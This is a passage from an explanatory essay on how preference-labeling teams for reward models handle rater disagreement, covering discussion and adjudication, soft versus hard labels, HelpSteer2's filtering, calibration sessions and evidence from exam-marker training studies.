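In a discussion, the two raters who disagree explain their choices and try to agree on an answer. Hazra and colleagues used this procedure with six undergraduates who checked whether students' questions were scientifically sound and realistic. Two of them labeled each question independently, then talked through any disagreement live. If they could not agree, a senior researcher decided. Most of these questions were about facts. For example, one relied on a wrong integral, an error that an undergraduate can look up and concede.

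Discussion is also popular in essay scoring, especially where money is short, because it doesn't require a third person (Trace, Janssen and Meier, 2017, *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment*). But Sevgi-Sole and Ünaldı observe in *Rater Negotiation Scheme* that researchers have paid little attention to how raters negotiate.

The evidence on whether discussion makes scores more accurate is mixed. Johnson, Penny and colleagues (2005) found that discussed scores correlated more closely with experts' scores than averaged scores did. Clauser, Clyman and Swanson (1999) found that discussion did very little to make scores more precise. Smolik (2008) concluded that discussion was an unsatisfactory way to settle scores but could be useful for training. Trace and colleagues found that it could reduce rater bias and help raters understand the scale, which also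 suggests that much of its value lies in helping raters score later essays. In Ofqual's experiment, discussed marks did better than a single examiner's. All of these studies involved scoring against criteria or a mark scheme, where an expert's score is a far more reasonable standard than it would be for someone's taste in emails.

When a comparison has a right answer and no ties are allowed, one of two disagreeing raters must be right, so discussion helps only if that rater wins more than half the time. If the right rater wins 90% of the time, two ordinary raters do as well as the adjudicator in the first example, without an expert. If the more confident speaker always wins and confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the final accuracy is 80%, the same as one rater working alone. Rank can have a similar effect. If a senior rater is right 85% of the time, a junior rater is right 75% of the time,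 and the junior rater always gives way, the final labels are the same as the senior rater's alone.

This failure is easy to miss because the team records "consensus reached" in either case. *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020) used recorded discussions between experienced raters to examine whether both took an equal part in reaching the score. A labeling team can more simply save both original labels and count how often each person's choice becomes the final one. If the same person wins 30 of 40 discussions between a pair, luck is an unlikely explanation, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 450 times. She may still just be the better rater, which the team can check by giving a blind third reviewer a sample of the disputes she won.

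Three ground rules should reduce the pressure to agree. Both people should commit to a label before the meeting, the junior person should speak first, and "we still disagree" should be an acceptable outcome. The last rule is particularly important for preferences. If a discussion can end only in consensus, a rater who likes short emails has to either pretend she has changed her mind or prolong the meeting.

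### Written argument and a second vote

Raters can also exchange reasons without meeting. Each one writes a sentence or two in favor of her choice, reads the other's argument without a name attached, and votes again. If the votes still differ, the comparison goes to a third person, who sees both arguments. This prevents a rater from prevailing by talking the loudest, makes rank harder to detect, and leaves a record that the team can use to improve its guidelines.

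Some projects already collect most of what an adjudicator needs. Nvidia's raters wrote a short justification for every preference. Hazra and colleagues required their undergraduates and doctoral students to explain a label of "invalid", "misaligned" or "borderline", but not a positive one. For adjudication, it would be better to have a reason from both raters. Otherwise, the adjudicator compares an explained label with an unexplained one, which gives the explained label an obvious advantage.

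A second vote can greatly reduce the adjudicator's caseload while improving accuracy only slightly, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Take the 320 disputes from the first example, and suppose that after reading the other rater's argument, 60% of the raters who were wrong switch to the right answer and 10% of those who were right switch to the wrong one. The two raters now agree on the right answer in about 173 cases and on the wrong one in about 13, leaving 134 disputes. If the adjudicator settles those with 90% accuracy, the final accuracy is 93.4%, compared with 92.8% without the second vote, and she has 134 cases to settle instead of 320.

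If bad arguments persuade people as easily as good ones, the second vote does harm. Suppose 40% of the raters who were right and 40% of those who were wrong switch. The raters then agree on the right answer in 77 cases and on the wrong one in another 77. The adjudicator sees only the remaining 166, and the final accuracy falls to 86.7%. The 77 wrong agreements also look more reliable than before, because two people considered the arguments and reached the same view. Fluent writing, confident claims and long explanations could all persuade raters whether or not the argument is right.

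It is worth testing the procedure on comparisons with known answers before relying on it, and counting how many votes switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The team should also keep the first votes, since the second votes are not independent.

When annotators disagree about a preference, their reasons may be more useful than a second vote, because they can show whether the dispute came from a mistake, a gap in the guidelines or a difference in taste. If it came from taste, there is no error for further discussion to correct.

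### Letting the adjudicator leave a dispute open

Most adjudication forms require a winner, but Hazra and colleagues let their senior researcher decide that a question was ambiguous when two stages of checking conflicted. In 57 of 1,500 cases (3.8%), the undergraduates had accepted a question as valid but a doctoral student thought it did not fit its assigned risk. Ambiguity was more common than error in this small group of conflicts. The team kept and flagged 36 good questions that reasonably fitted more than one category, and removed 21 that missed their target.

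A preference team can let its adjudicator rule that a careful rater could choose either response, instead of having to pick "A" or "B". She would use this third verdict when she finds no factual error, broken instruction or guideline rule that favors one response.

A tired reviewer may leave a comparison open to avoid deciding it, so the team should have a second person judge some of those comparisons. The team should also ask the adjudicator to record which error or rule decided each comparison she settled. If she can't name one, she has probably just added another vote, and the team has to decide whether a two-to-one vote is enough to settle the label.

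## What should be done with a label once it has been adjudicated?

Suppose three raters compare the two emails to the landlord. Two choose the firm one (B), one chooses the friendly one (A), and an adjudicator sides with the majority. The team now holds four judgments on one comparison, and it can:

- replace the raters' labels with the adjudicator's, so that the reward model sees only "B over A"
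- drop the comparison, so that the reward model learns nothing from it
- keep "B over A" but give it less weight than an undisputed label
- keep the whole spread of votes and train towards a two-thirds preference for B
- write the adjudicator's reason into the guidelines as a precedent for later comparisons
- use the comparison to test whether new raters reach the adjudicator's answer.

Precedents and test items change future labels, so a team that creates them still has to choose what the reward model sees now.

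### One comparison under a hard and a soft label

A hard label names one winner, while a soft label gives each response a share, such as 2/3 for B and 1/3 for A. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI, considers soft labels especially natural where the right answer is subjective. A team can get the shares by counting votes or by asking raters for probabilities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response, so two votes for B and one tie would give B a share of 5/6.

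Write Δ for the gap between the two scores, r_B − r_A. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

hard label: −ln σ(Δ)

soft label: −(2/3) ln σ(Δ) − (1/3) ln σ(−Δ)

Training pushes on the gap with a strength of 1 − σ(Δ) under the hard label and 2/3 − σ(Δ) under the soft one:

| Gap | Predicted chance of B | Hard label: loss and push | Soft label: loss and push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69, widen by 0.50 | 0.69, widen by 0.17 |
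| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47, widen by 0.38 | 0.64, widen by 0.04 |
| 0.69 | 67% | 0.41, widen by 0.33 | 0.64, no push |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13, widen by 0.12 | 0.79, narrow by 0.21 |

Training on the hard label keeps widening the gap, however wide it already is. Training on the soft label moves the gap toward ln 2, or about 0.69, where the model predicts a two-thirds chance of B, and narrows the gap if it is already wider than that. Giving the hard label a weight of 1/3 makes its gradient a third as large, but training on this comparison alone would still widen the gap indefinitely.

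A team can train on soft labels without a special formula by entering the three votes as three separate training examples. Their losses add up to three times the soft loss, so the target is the same. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove a similar result for drawing one vote at random on each pass through the data. They also tested it on 10,000 images that many people had labeled. Models trained on drawn votes and on soft labels predicted the spread of votes about equally well, with losses of 0.505 and 0.510, while models trained on majority labels did worse, with a loss of 0.728. The algebra also applies to preferences, but the size of that difference may not carry over, because most pictures have a right answer.

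### What the reward model learns from many comparisons

A reward model sees thousands of comparisons, many of them alike, and it learns from how the labels fall across similar ones. Suppose two thirds of a large pool of raters prefer firm emails, and the team collects labels on many pairs like this one. The way it settles each pair determines what share of them end up labeled "firm", and so how strong a preference the model learns:

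| How the team settles each comparison | Share labeled "firm" | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, or every vote kept | 67% | 0.69 |
| Majority of three raters | 74% | 1.05 |
| Two raters; a reviewer who likes firm emails settles disputes | 89% | 2.08 |
| Two raters; a reviewer who likes friendly emails settles disputes | 44% | −0.22 |

A majority vote exaggerates the pool's preference. An adjudicator with a settled taste can more than double that preference or reverse it, even though she decides only the 44% of comparisons on which the two raters disagree. Using one rater per comparison is cheapest, and it preserves the range of opinion as long as the team assigns similar comparisons to many different raters.

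With only three votes, the shares for any single comparison are rough. An evenly divided pool produces a two-to-one split 75% of the time, and a pool that favors one side nine to one still does so 27% of the time. These errors average out over many similar pairs, but a two-thirds share for those two emails is unreliable on its own.

Soft labels also need some care when a team skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that soft labels led to better responses than binary ones by reducing over-optimization, in which a model keeps optimizing its training signal after people stop benefiting. But averaging the losses for the two answers, as in the formula above, produced worse responses than the paper's proposed method, even though it fitted the spread of preferences much better.

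### How HelpSteer2 raised its agreement

The best-documented case of a team choosing a single clean label is Nvidia's HelpSteer2, a 2024 dataset that many later reward models used. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Scale AI managed about 1,000 raters in the United States. The raters saw the two responses to each prompt one after the other and scored each separately, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness and four other qualities.

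Three raters scored every response. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more raters scored it, and Nvidia kept the three scores closest to each other. Scale AI put each annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks, and removed the work of raters it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Nvidia then dropped a prompt and both its responses if the three closest helpfulness scores for either response were still more than two points apart, which removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, Scale AI and Nvidia excluded roughly half of all annotations.

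Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 |
| After dropping disputed samples | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 |

The paper describes three changes made between the agreement figures of 0.465 and 0.706. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, began keeping only the three closest scores, and had the vendor remove raters who disagreed with the rest. Their conference slides present the rise as the result of working with the vendor on how raters read the guidelines, but the other two changes selected for agreement. The rise therefore doesn't measure the effect of better instructions alone, because it compares early scores, much as they came in, with selected scores from a changed group of raters.

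Removing scores probably accounts for much of the increase in agreement. An average of 3.41 raters per response implies that about one response in five went to five raters, and those were the responses with the widest disagreements. The weighted kappa squares each difference, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point one. If the first three scores are 0, 0 and 4 and the next two are both 0, the team keeps three zeros, and a severe disagreement becomes perfect agreement without any rater changing a score.

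The same project offers a cleaner test, because its raters also compared the two responses directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a raw kappa of 0.489 for these comparisons. Keeping the three closest judgments and dropping comparisons where those three still differed widely raised it to 0.843, and dropping ties raised it to 0.878. Selection alone therefore added more than the whole rise from 0.465 to 0.706, though on a different scale. The clarifications may still have helped, but neither the paper nor the slides give the figure needed to measure how much, which is the kappa for all the helpfulness scores that raters gave after the clarifications, before any were removed.

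### What disappears when a team drops disputes

*HelpSteer2-Preference* excludes from reward model training every comparison on which the three retained raters split two to one. The scale runs from −3 to +3 and skips zero, so if the raters favor different responses and any judgment is stronger than "slightly better", the judgments span at least three points and the team drops the comparison. If all three judgments are slight, they average out to a tie, which the team also drops. The team would therefore drop the emails to the landlord however strongly the raters felt about them.

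Wang and colleagues say that a near-zero average signals low confidence and may add noise. For the later dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, they explain that wide disagreement suggests either that the task is too subjective or that raters missed something important. Another look could recover a good label if raters missed something, but if the task is subjective, the spread of votes is itself the finding.

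*Omni-Reward* discarded 15% of its samples for lack of consensus, even though its three annotators all studied computer science and judged each sample by a written criterion. It had already removed samples with unsuitable criteria, and 3,725 pairs remained after both steps.

But Omni-Reward used these pairs to test reward models, and a test needs an answer key. Even Zhang and colleagues, who want to preserve disagreement in training data, recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses. They examined the 50 most divisive prompts in one such benchmark, WildBench. In 21 of them, some models complied with a request and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify a vague request, and the judge preferred a different response five times. A score on these items mostly measures whether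 the model shares the judge's policy. Dropping disputed items from a test set is therefore reasonable if the team reports how many it dropped.

### One clean standard or every vote

The argument for training on a clean standard is that conflicting labels make the model harder to train. Wang and colleagues collected several ratings per response because their early experiments suggested that agreement between raters was crucial. Their results are consistent with this. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the same base model reached 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when trained on its predecessor, which had one rater per response. But HelpSteer2 also had new prompts and responses from stronger models, so the gain can't be attributed to filtering the labels. OpenAI's summarization team compared filtered with unfiltered labels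 and found that filtering generally did not help.

Other researchers object that a single label misrepresents people who disagree for good reasons. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh cite Plank (2022) among those who hold that disagreement can reflect several plausible readings. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several judgments are valid, the method of combining them determines which interpretations reach the reward model. Davani and colleagues (2022) proposed instead training a model to predict each annotator's labels as a separate task, using a shared representation. This keeps the annotators' views separate, and the team can still combine the predictions by majority vote at the end, as one of the baselines in *Perspectives in Play* (2025) does.

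Keeping all the votes is not enough for an ordinary reward model to identify disputed pairs, though. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and on all individual labels, then measured how often each model scored the responses in a random disputed pair closer together than those in a random other pair. Guessing would give 50%. On the MultiPref data, the figure was 46% for the model trained on majority labels and 44% for the one trained on all labels. Training on all labels also made the model less confident about pairs on which raters agreed, lowering its average prediction for them from 79% to 67%.

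A single score per response may be poorly suited to identifying disputed pairs. A small gap between two emails' scores can mean that everyone finds them about equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response. These models picked out disputed pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. They chose the preferred response about as accurately as single-score models.

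Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how the amount of disagreement in the training data affects a reward model. They took OpenAI's summary comparisons that had more than one rater and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one selected at random. The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model on a random test set, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate. Of the four models, the high-agreement one correlated best with experts' ratings of factual consistency in news summaries (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the balanced one correlated best with their ratings of coherence and relevance (0.54 and 0.74).

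Their explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, and a model trained only on such pairs learns superficial signs of quality. This is a good argument against dropping every dispute, but weaker evidence for keeping the most divided comparisons, such as one where 22 raters split 11 to 11. The study used hard labels, which are arbitrary when raters split evenly, so the poor result for the lowest-agreement set may partly reflect the labels rather than the comparisons. The study also covered only summaries, and the random set's results were close to the balanced set's.

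On this evidence, a team should correct labels that are mistaken and otherwise keep the individual votes. The votes take up little storage, and the team can compute a majority from them later but can't recover them from a majority label. However, if a company wants its model to follow one policy, for example on when to refuse, the policy should override the minority, and the team should say that the label records the policy.

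### Does the dispute belong to the comparison?

Dropping a comparison because raters split assumes that the comparison is ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each pair at two different times, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them. Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices.

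The disputes in the two formats, however, mostly fell on different items. The overlap between the strongly disputed items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same items, and the size of the disagreement in one format correlated at 0.2 with its size in the other. They also compared people with language models as annotators, and likewise concluded that very few items are ambiguous for everyone.

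Some of the difference between formats in which items were disputed is chance, since each item had only two raters. The same pair of students would not have disagreed on exactly the same items if they had repeated the same format, and the study has no such repeat for comparison. Still, a team that drops disputed comparisons is probably removing a fairly arbitrary set that would look different under another form or another pair of raters. Its measured agreement will also rise. Dropping the strongly disputed choices, 13% of the total, raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72.

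### Telling a slip from a difference of taste

Everything so far depends on separating mistakes from preferences, and some rules do this only for easy cases. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out self-contradictory labels and models the remaining disagreement. But its example of valid disagreement is two annotators who prefer the same response and differ over how bad the other one is, which doesn't help separate mistakes from preferences when annotators prefer different responses.

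A more useful test is whether the rater would withdraw the label after seeing what she missed. The adjudicator writes down the fact, instruction or guideline that she thinks decides the comparison. Every rater who chose the other response reads the note, without names or vote counts, and chooses again. What the team does next depends on the answer:

- If the rater had overlooked the point and changes her choice, she had slipped, and the team replaces her label.
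- If she had seen the point and still prefers her response, and no guideline forbids it, this is a difference of taste, and her vote stays.
- If she reads the guideline differently, the team settles the reading, writes it down as a precedent, and relabels similar comparisons. HelpSteer2's team did the first part of this when it clarified how to judge helpfulness if the prompt itself is unclear.

When the adjudicator can't name anything to put in the note, the team can show the rater the comparison again a week later, with the responses swapped and her old answer hidden. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating and rewording comparisons like this, and excluding or giving less weight to answers that show no underlying preference. They still consider a weak preference, such as picking A in 75% of contexts, worth training on. One repeat is weak evidence, because a rater who guesses will match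 her earlier answer half the time. But if she repeats her choice on 18 of 20 disputed comparisons, she is almost certainly not guessing.

Only comparisons that a fact or a written rule can settle should become test items. A team might instead build a five-item test from disputes over taste and require four correct answers. If two thirds of careful raters agree with the adjudicator on each item, the team would reject 54% of careful raters, and those it hired would tend to share the adjudicator's taste.

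The team should apply the test to the majority as well as to the dissenter. In the emails to the landlord, the firm response gives the wrong day. The two raters who chose it and the adjudicator who sided with them may have missed this. Suppose the dissenter points out the error in her written reason, and the team shows that reason to the other two raters. One switches to the friendly email. The other had already noticed the error, thinks the tenant can quickly correct it, and still prefers the firm tone. The votes are now two to one for the friendly email, and the soft label for B, the firm email, falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

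## Do calibration meetings bring raters' judgments together?

Showing a rater what she missed in one email can correct one label. In a calibration session, ten raters, say, argue over a handful of comparisons so that they will judge the next thousand more alike. Exam boards have run the most useful experiments on this, because they train hundreds of examiners to apply one standard to work that reasonable people judge differently.

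### A session from start to finish

*Managing Subjectivity in Data Annotation* (King, Burleigh and Smith, 2026) describes how The Learning Agency, which builds datasets for education, aligns the judgments of people who rate career advice. In each of two or three rounds, annotators label a small sample, compare their labels with those of experienced coders, and discuss the differences. If the discussion changes the wording of the criteria, the agency updates the experienced coders' labels too. The rounds continue until agreement stops rising.

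A preference team could run a similar session for ten raters in about 90 minutes. Beforehand, the person leading it picks six comparisons to discuss and 40 more for a test, which she divides at random into two sets of 20. The six should represent problems that keep coming up, such as emails with legal claims, because a ruling on a freak case helps with nothing else. Each rater labels one of the test sets alone before the meeting. Then:

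1. Minutes 0 to 15: everyone labels the six comparisons in silence and writes a one-line reason for each. Nobody can change an answer afterwards.
2. Minutes 15 to 20: the leader shows all the votes at once, without names. On the emails to the landlord, six raters chose the firm one and four the friendly one.
3. Minutes 20 to 60: the group discusses the comparisons that split it, for up to ten minutes each. The least experienced rater speaks first. One of the four points out that the firm email gives the wrong day.
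4. Minutes 60 to 75: whoever owns the guidelines rules on each comparison. She may name an error, settle how to read a rule, or say that a careful rater could choose either response.
5. Minutes 75 to 90: the leader writes each ruling into the guidelines as a general sentence, such as "A wrong date counts for more than a better tone." The raters try to think of a case where the new sentence gives a bad result.

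The next day, each rater labels the other test set alone. These comparisons are new to her, so she can't answer them by remembering what the group decided.

The choice of examples in a calibration meeting seems to matter. AlphaPlus Consultancy's *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for Ofqual, describes an experiment by Xi and Mollaun with Indian raters of spoken English. Two groups went through similar training, but one heard more speech samples from native speakers of Indian languages, and its marking improved significantly. If a team's raters mostly disagree about legal claims, comparing poems will probably do little to bring their judgments together.

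### Why agreement on the discussed comparisons proves little

If the ten raters label the six comparisons again at the end of the meeting and agree on nearly all of them, this shows that they took in the rulings they had just heard. It doesn't show that they would agree on new comparisons. The 95% agreement among OpenAI's researchers has the same weakness, because they had already discussed those cases.

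Agreement on the discussed items can also rise even if the meeting has no effect. The leader picks comparisons that split the group, and some of those splits are due to chance. If each rater has a 70% chance, on any given day, of choosing the friendly email in a comparison, ten raters will sometimes divide five to five, and only 44% of the possible pairs of raters will agree. If they all judged the comparison again a week later without having met, the expected figure would be 58%. A team that held a meeting in between would probably credit the meeting with those 14 percentage points.

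A fresh set avoids both problems, but it may be easier than the first. If agreement varies by about 20 percentage points from one comparison to the next, the difference between two sets of 20 has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a rise from 73% to 80% could easily be luck. The team can reduce this problem by giving half the raters set X before the meeting and set Y afterwards, and giving the other half the sets in the opposite order. Every comparison then has five labels from before the meeting and five from after. Even so, the team will probably need several sessions to show a modest effect.

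### What training did for examiners

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) studied 16 raters, half of them inexperienced, on an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. They scored overlapping selections from 60 essays before and after training. The training did more to make each rater self-consistent than to give the raters a common standard, and some remained stricter than others. Eckes, who studies language tests, cites other research that also found marked differences in strictness after training.

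Sometimes training doesn't even make raters more consistent. A review by AlphaPlus Consultancy reports that when Elder and colleagues (2007) trained markers online at a New Zealand university, the markers' consistency barely changed, though they differed somewhat less in strictness. Knoch (2011) followed a language test for health workers over eight sittings and found that feedback helped no more than chance would. AlphaPlus calls the evidence on which features of training help "neither coherent nor strong".

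#### Do examiners need to meet?

Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004), in *What makes marking reliable?*, tested the effect of meetings on examiners of GCSE history, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. All the examiners received the mark scheme and examples of marked work. One group then attended a meeting where the principal examiner decided how to read the mark scheme, a second group met and decided this by consensus, and a third did not meet. All three groups then marked a second batch of scripts, and the reliability of their marking did not differ significantly.

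This is weaker evidence against meetings than it sounds, because a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed with only about 45 examiners. Greatorex, Baird and Bell (2002) also suggest in *Tools for the trade* that the examiners may already have shared a standard, since they had all marked another history paper that summer. New preference raters may not have a shared standard.

Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2009), in *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking*, randomly assigned 12 new and 12 experienced psychology examiners to train with or without a meeting. Everyone marked practice answers, received a senior examiner's marks and written explanations, and then had a telephone call about a further batch. Half also traveled to Cambridge to discuss some of the practice answers with the senior examiners. The others opened an envelope containing the explanations for those answers.

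All the examiners marked separate batches of answers before and after training. Some answers were to questions covered in the training, and others were to very similar questions that it did not cover. The table shows the average distance between an examiner's mark and the senior examiner's. The figures after training are adjusted for differences between the groups before training.

| Questions | Before | After, with meeting | After, no meeting |
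|---|---|---|---|
| Two-mark answers, covered in training | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Two-mark answers, not covered | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Four-mark answer, covered | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Four-mark answer, not covered | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Essays out of 12, covered | 2.14 | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| Essays out of 12, not covered | 2.04 | 1.51 | 1.35 |

The meeting helped slightly with the short answers, by 0.04 of a mark on the two-mark questions in the training. On the essays, which are the closest to preference labeling, examiners who did not attend did slightly better. On the essay questions used in the training, new examiners who had attended were still 1.81 marks away from the senior examiner, compared with 1.51 for those who had not. Everybody got worse on one four-mark question, and Raikes and colleagues could not explain why.

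They called the benefit of meeting "variable, small and questionable", which seems fair. But I would put little weight on the individual differences, since each group had only six people and the statistical tests treated thousands of marks from about two dozen examiners as if they were independent.

The last row of the table shows that examiners improved as much on essay questions the training did not cover as on those it did, which may interest a labeling team more than the effect of the meeting. The paper cites this as evidence that the examiners had learned something transferable. That may be right, but every examiner in the experiment received some training, so practice alone, or an easier second batch, could have produced the same improvement. A third group that marked both batches with no training in between would have shown whether the training was responsible.

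#### Online or in a room

Experienced raters train much faster online than face to face. In *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*, Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers (2010) gave three groups of 40 raters with similar backgrounds the same materials for scoring school essays from 1 to 4. One group trained online from home, another online at a scoring center, and the third together in a room with an instructor. Each rater then scored the same 400 essays.

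| Group | Hours of training | Exact agreement with expert scores | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, at home | 3.4 | 57% | 0.72 |
| Online, at a center | 4.75 | 58% | 0.70 |
| With an instructor | 12 | 57% | 0.69 |

None of the differences in quality was statistically significant. Wolfe and colleagues think the group session took longer partly because everyone had to go at the pace of the slowest rater. All three groups received training, so the study couldn't measure the effect of the training itself.

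It does show how a test at the end of training can overstate raters' accuracy. To qualify, a rater had to match the expert score on seven out of ten essays in at least one of three attempts, each with different essays. In every group, 98% of raters qualified, but they then matched only 57–58% of the scores in the main task. Someone with a true rate of 57% would pass such a test by luck about two times in three, and the qualifying essays were probably also clearer examples.

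#### People like meetings anyway

After their experiment, 35 history examiners answered a questionnaire. On average, they rated the usefulness of meetings at 6.25 out of 7, level with the mark scheme, although the experiment had found no benefit from meetings. Examiners told Greatorex and colleagues that meetings gave them confidence and made them feel part of a team. Those are decent reasons to hold a meeting occasionally, but a team can't tell from a satisfaction survey whether its meetings work. AlphaPlus Consultancy mentions research in which the markers who benefited from training disliked it, while those who liked it had not improved.

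#### A more favorable result from text and speech annotation

*What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined 346 agreement figures from 96 projects in which people either chose the right sense of an ambiguous word or transcribed the sounds or melody of speech. Agreement averaged 81% among annotators with training (86% after intensive training, 75% after light training) and 70% among those without.

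These are comparisons between projects, not experiments. A project that can afford a week of training can probably also afford better guidelines and more careful annotators. Some of the figures are also uncertain. Bayerl and Paul report 78% agreement on transcribing sounds after intensive training and 26% after none, but the 26% appears to rest on just three agreement figures. They found no significant effect of training on agreement when annotators chose word senses.

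Where projects gave the length of training, Bayerl and Paul counted two days or more as intensive and one day or less as light. A 90-minute calibration session would therefore count as light training, which did no better than none for transcribing the melody of speech (agreement was 83% in both cases). Training can also teach transcribers a great deal, because they have to learn a notation that somebody else defined, while a rater can already form a preference between two emails without it.

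### Strictness cancels out when a rater compares two responses

Much of what examiner training tries to correct is strictness, and strictness matters far less in a comparison than in a mark.

The many-facet Rasch model, which Cushing Weigle used, shows why. It treats a score as the outcome of several influences, or facets. *The Analysis of Rater Effects* gives the usual three for a writing test, which are the student, the task and the rater. Adapted to responses from a language model, the formula is

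ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = q − d − s − t_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) the probability that she gives the score just below. Here q is the quality of the response, d is the difficulty of the prompt, s is the rater's severity, and t_k is how hard it is to reach score k from the one below. A stricter rater has a higher s, which makes a high score less likely for every response she reads.

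Now suppose the same rater scores two responses to the same prompt. At any step of the scale, the difference between them is

(q_B − d − s − t_k) − (q_A − d − s − t_k) = q_B − q_A

When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, her severity and the prompt's difficulty cancel out. The Bradley-Terry model predicts her choice from the remaining difference in quality.

Take two raters who can only accept or reject each email to the landlord. The firm email (B) has a quality of 1.2 and the friendly one (A) 0.7, and we can set the other terms to zero. The lenient rater has a severity of −1 and the strict one +1:

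| Rater | Accepts A | Accepts B | Chance that it is B, if she accepts only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 85% | 90% | 62% |
| Strict | 43% | 55% | 62% |

If these two raters scored each email on its own, their scores would differ so much that an exam board would want to retrain at least one of them. But when they compare emails, they make the same choices. A meeting that persuaded the strict rater to be more generous would not change her preference labels.

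This changes how the examiner studies apply to preferences. Cushing Weigle found that raters still differed in strictness after training, which matters much less for a preference team than for an exam board. Raikes and colleagues measured the distance between marks, which includes differences in strictness, so some of the improvement they found would not carry over. King and colleagues found that many annotators were too harsh at first because they compared each response with what they would have written. That was a problem for ratings, but in a comparison the same harshness would count against both responses.

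Measures that ignore strictness, such as the correlations that Wolfe and colleagues report, are a better guide. Those correlations show no advantage for meeting in person. In *Online or face-to-face*, Chamberlain and Taylor (2011) had examiners mark 30 history scripts before training and another 30 after it. The examiners ranked the scripts more consistently and marked them more accurately after training. Both improvements were significant, and they were similar in size online and face to face. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for preference teams, because ranking scripts is close to choosing the better of two responses, although history examiners have a mark scheme to rank by.

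Strictness can still affect the labels in other ways. Some raters say "much better" readily and others hardly ever do, so raters who always choose the same response may still report different strengths of preference. Strict raters also reject both responses more often, if the form allows it. And if a team makes pairs out of separate scores from different raters, as the Polish consortium did for some of its data, differences in strictness affect the comparisons in full.

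### What is left to disagree about

Two raters with the same severity can still choose different emails, because they care about different things. A simple way to write this down is to give each rater her own weights:

gap for this rater = w_accuracy × (difference in accuracy) + w_firmness × (difference in firmness) + w_brevity × (difference in brevity)

Suppose the firm email scores one unit lower than the friendly one on accuracy, one unit higher on firmness and one unit lower on brevity. It is less accurate because it gives the wrong day. Rater 1 gives accuracy, firmness and brevity weights of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2, so her gap is −0.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, and she chooses the firm email 62% of the time. Rater 2's weights are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3, so her gap is −1.0, and she chooses it 27% of the time.

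Suppose the group rules that a wrong date counts for more than a better tone, and Rater 1 raises her weight on accuracy to 1.5. Her gap then falls to −0.5, and her chance of choosing the firm email falls to 38%. The ruling has brought the two raters closer, but Rater 1 still prefers firm letters and will show it in comparisons where both responses are accurate.

The extended Rasch model can detect differences like these by identifying raters who are harsher or more lenient than usual on particular work. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* found that several trainees rated specific crews inconsistently after a training program for crew assessors, and it recommends that the trainer ask them why. Eckes cites a finding that raters accounted for as much as 49% of the variation in judgments that required inference. That figure includes both raters' general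 severity, which cancels out when the same rater compares two items, and their reactions to particular cases, which don't cancel out.

A calibration session for preferences should focus on trade-offs. The leader can choose pairs that set one quality against another, such as the same advice in 60 words and in 200, or a curt answer that is correct and a warm one with a small error. If one rater chooses the warm answer in seven out of eight pairs of the second kind and the others choose it in two, the group can discuss how serious an error has to be to outweigh a warm tone, and put the answer in the guidelines.

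General warnings about bias are probably less useful. Wolfe and colleagues review earlier research in which warning raters about typical errors made them less lenient, but sometimes less accurate than raters who were taught what to look for in the work or had no training. Combining the two kinds of training worked best. For preferences, a warning against leniency wouldn't help, but "don't be swayed by length" might if the guidelines also specify when a longer answer deserves to win.

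### Conformity, or a shared standard?

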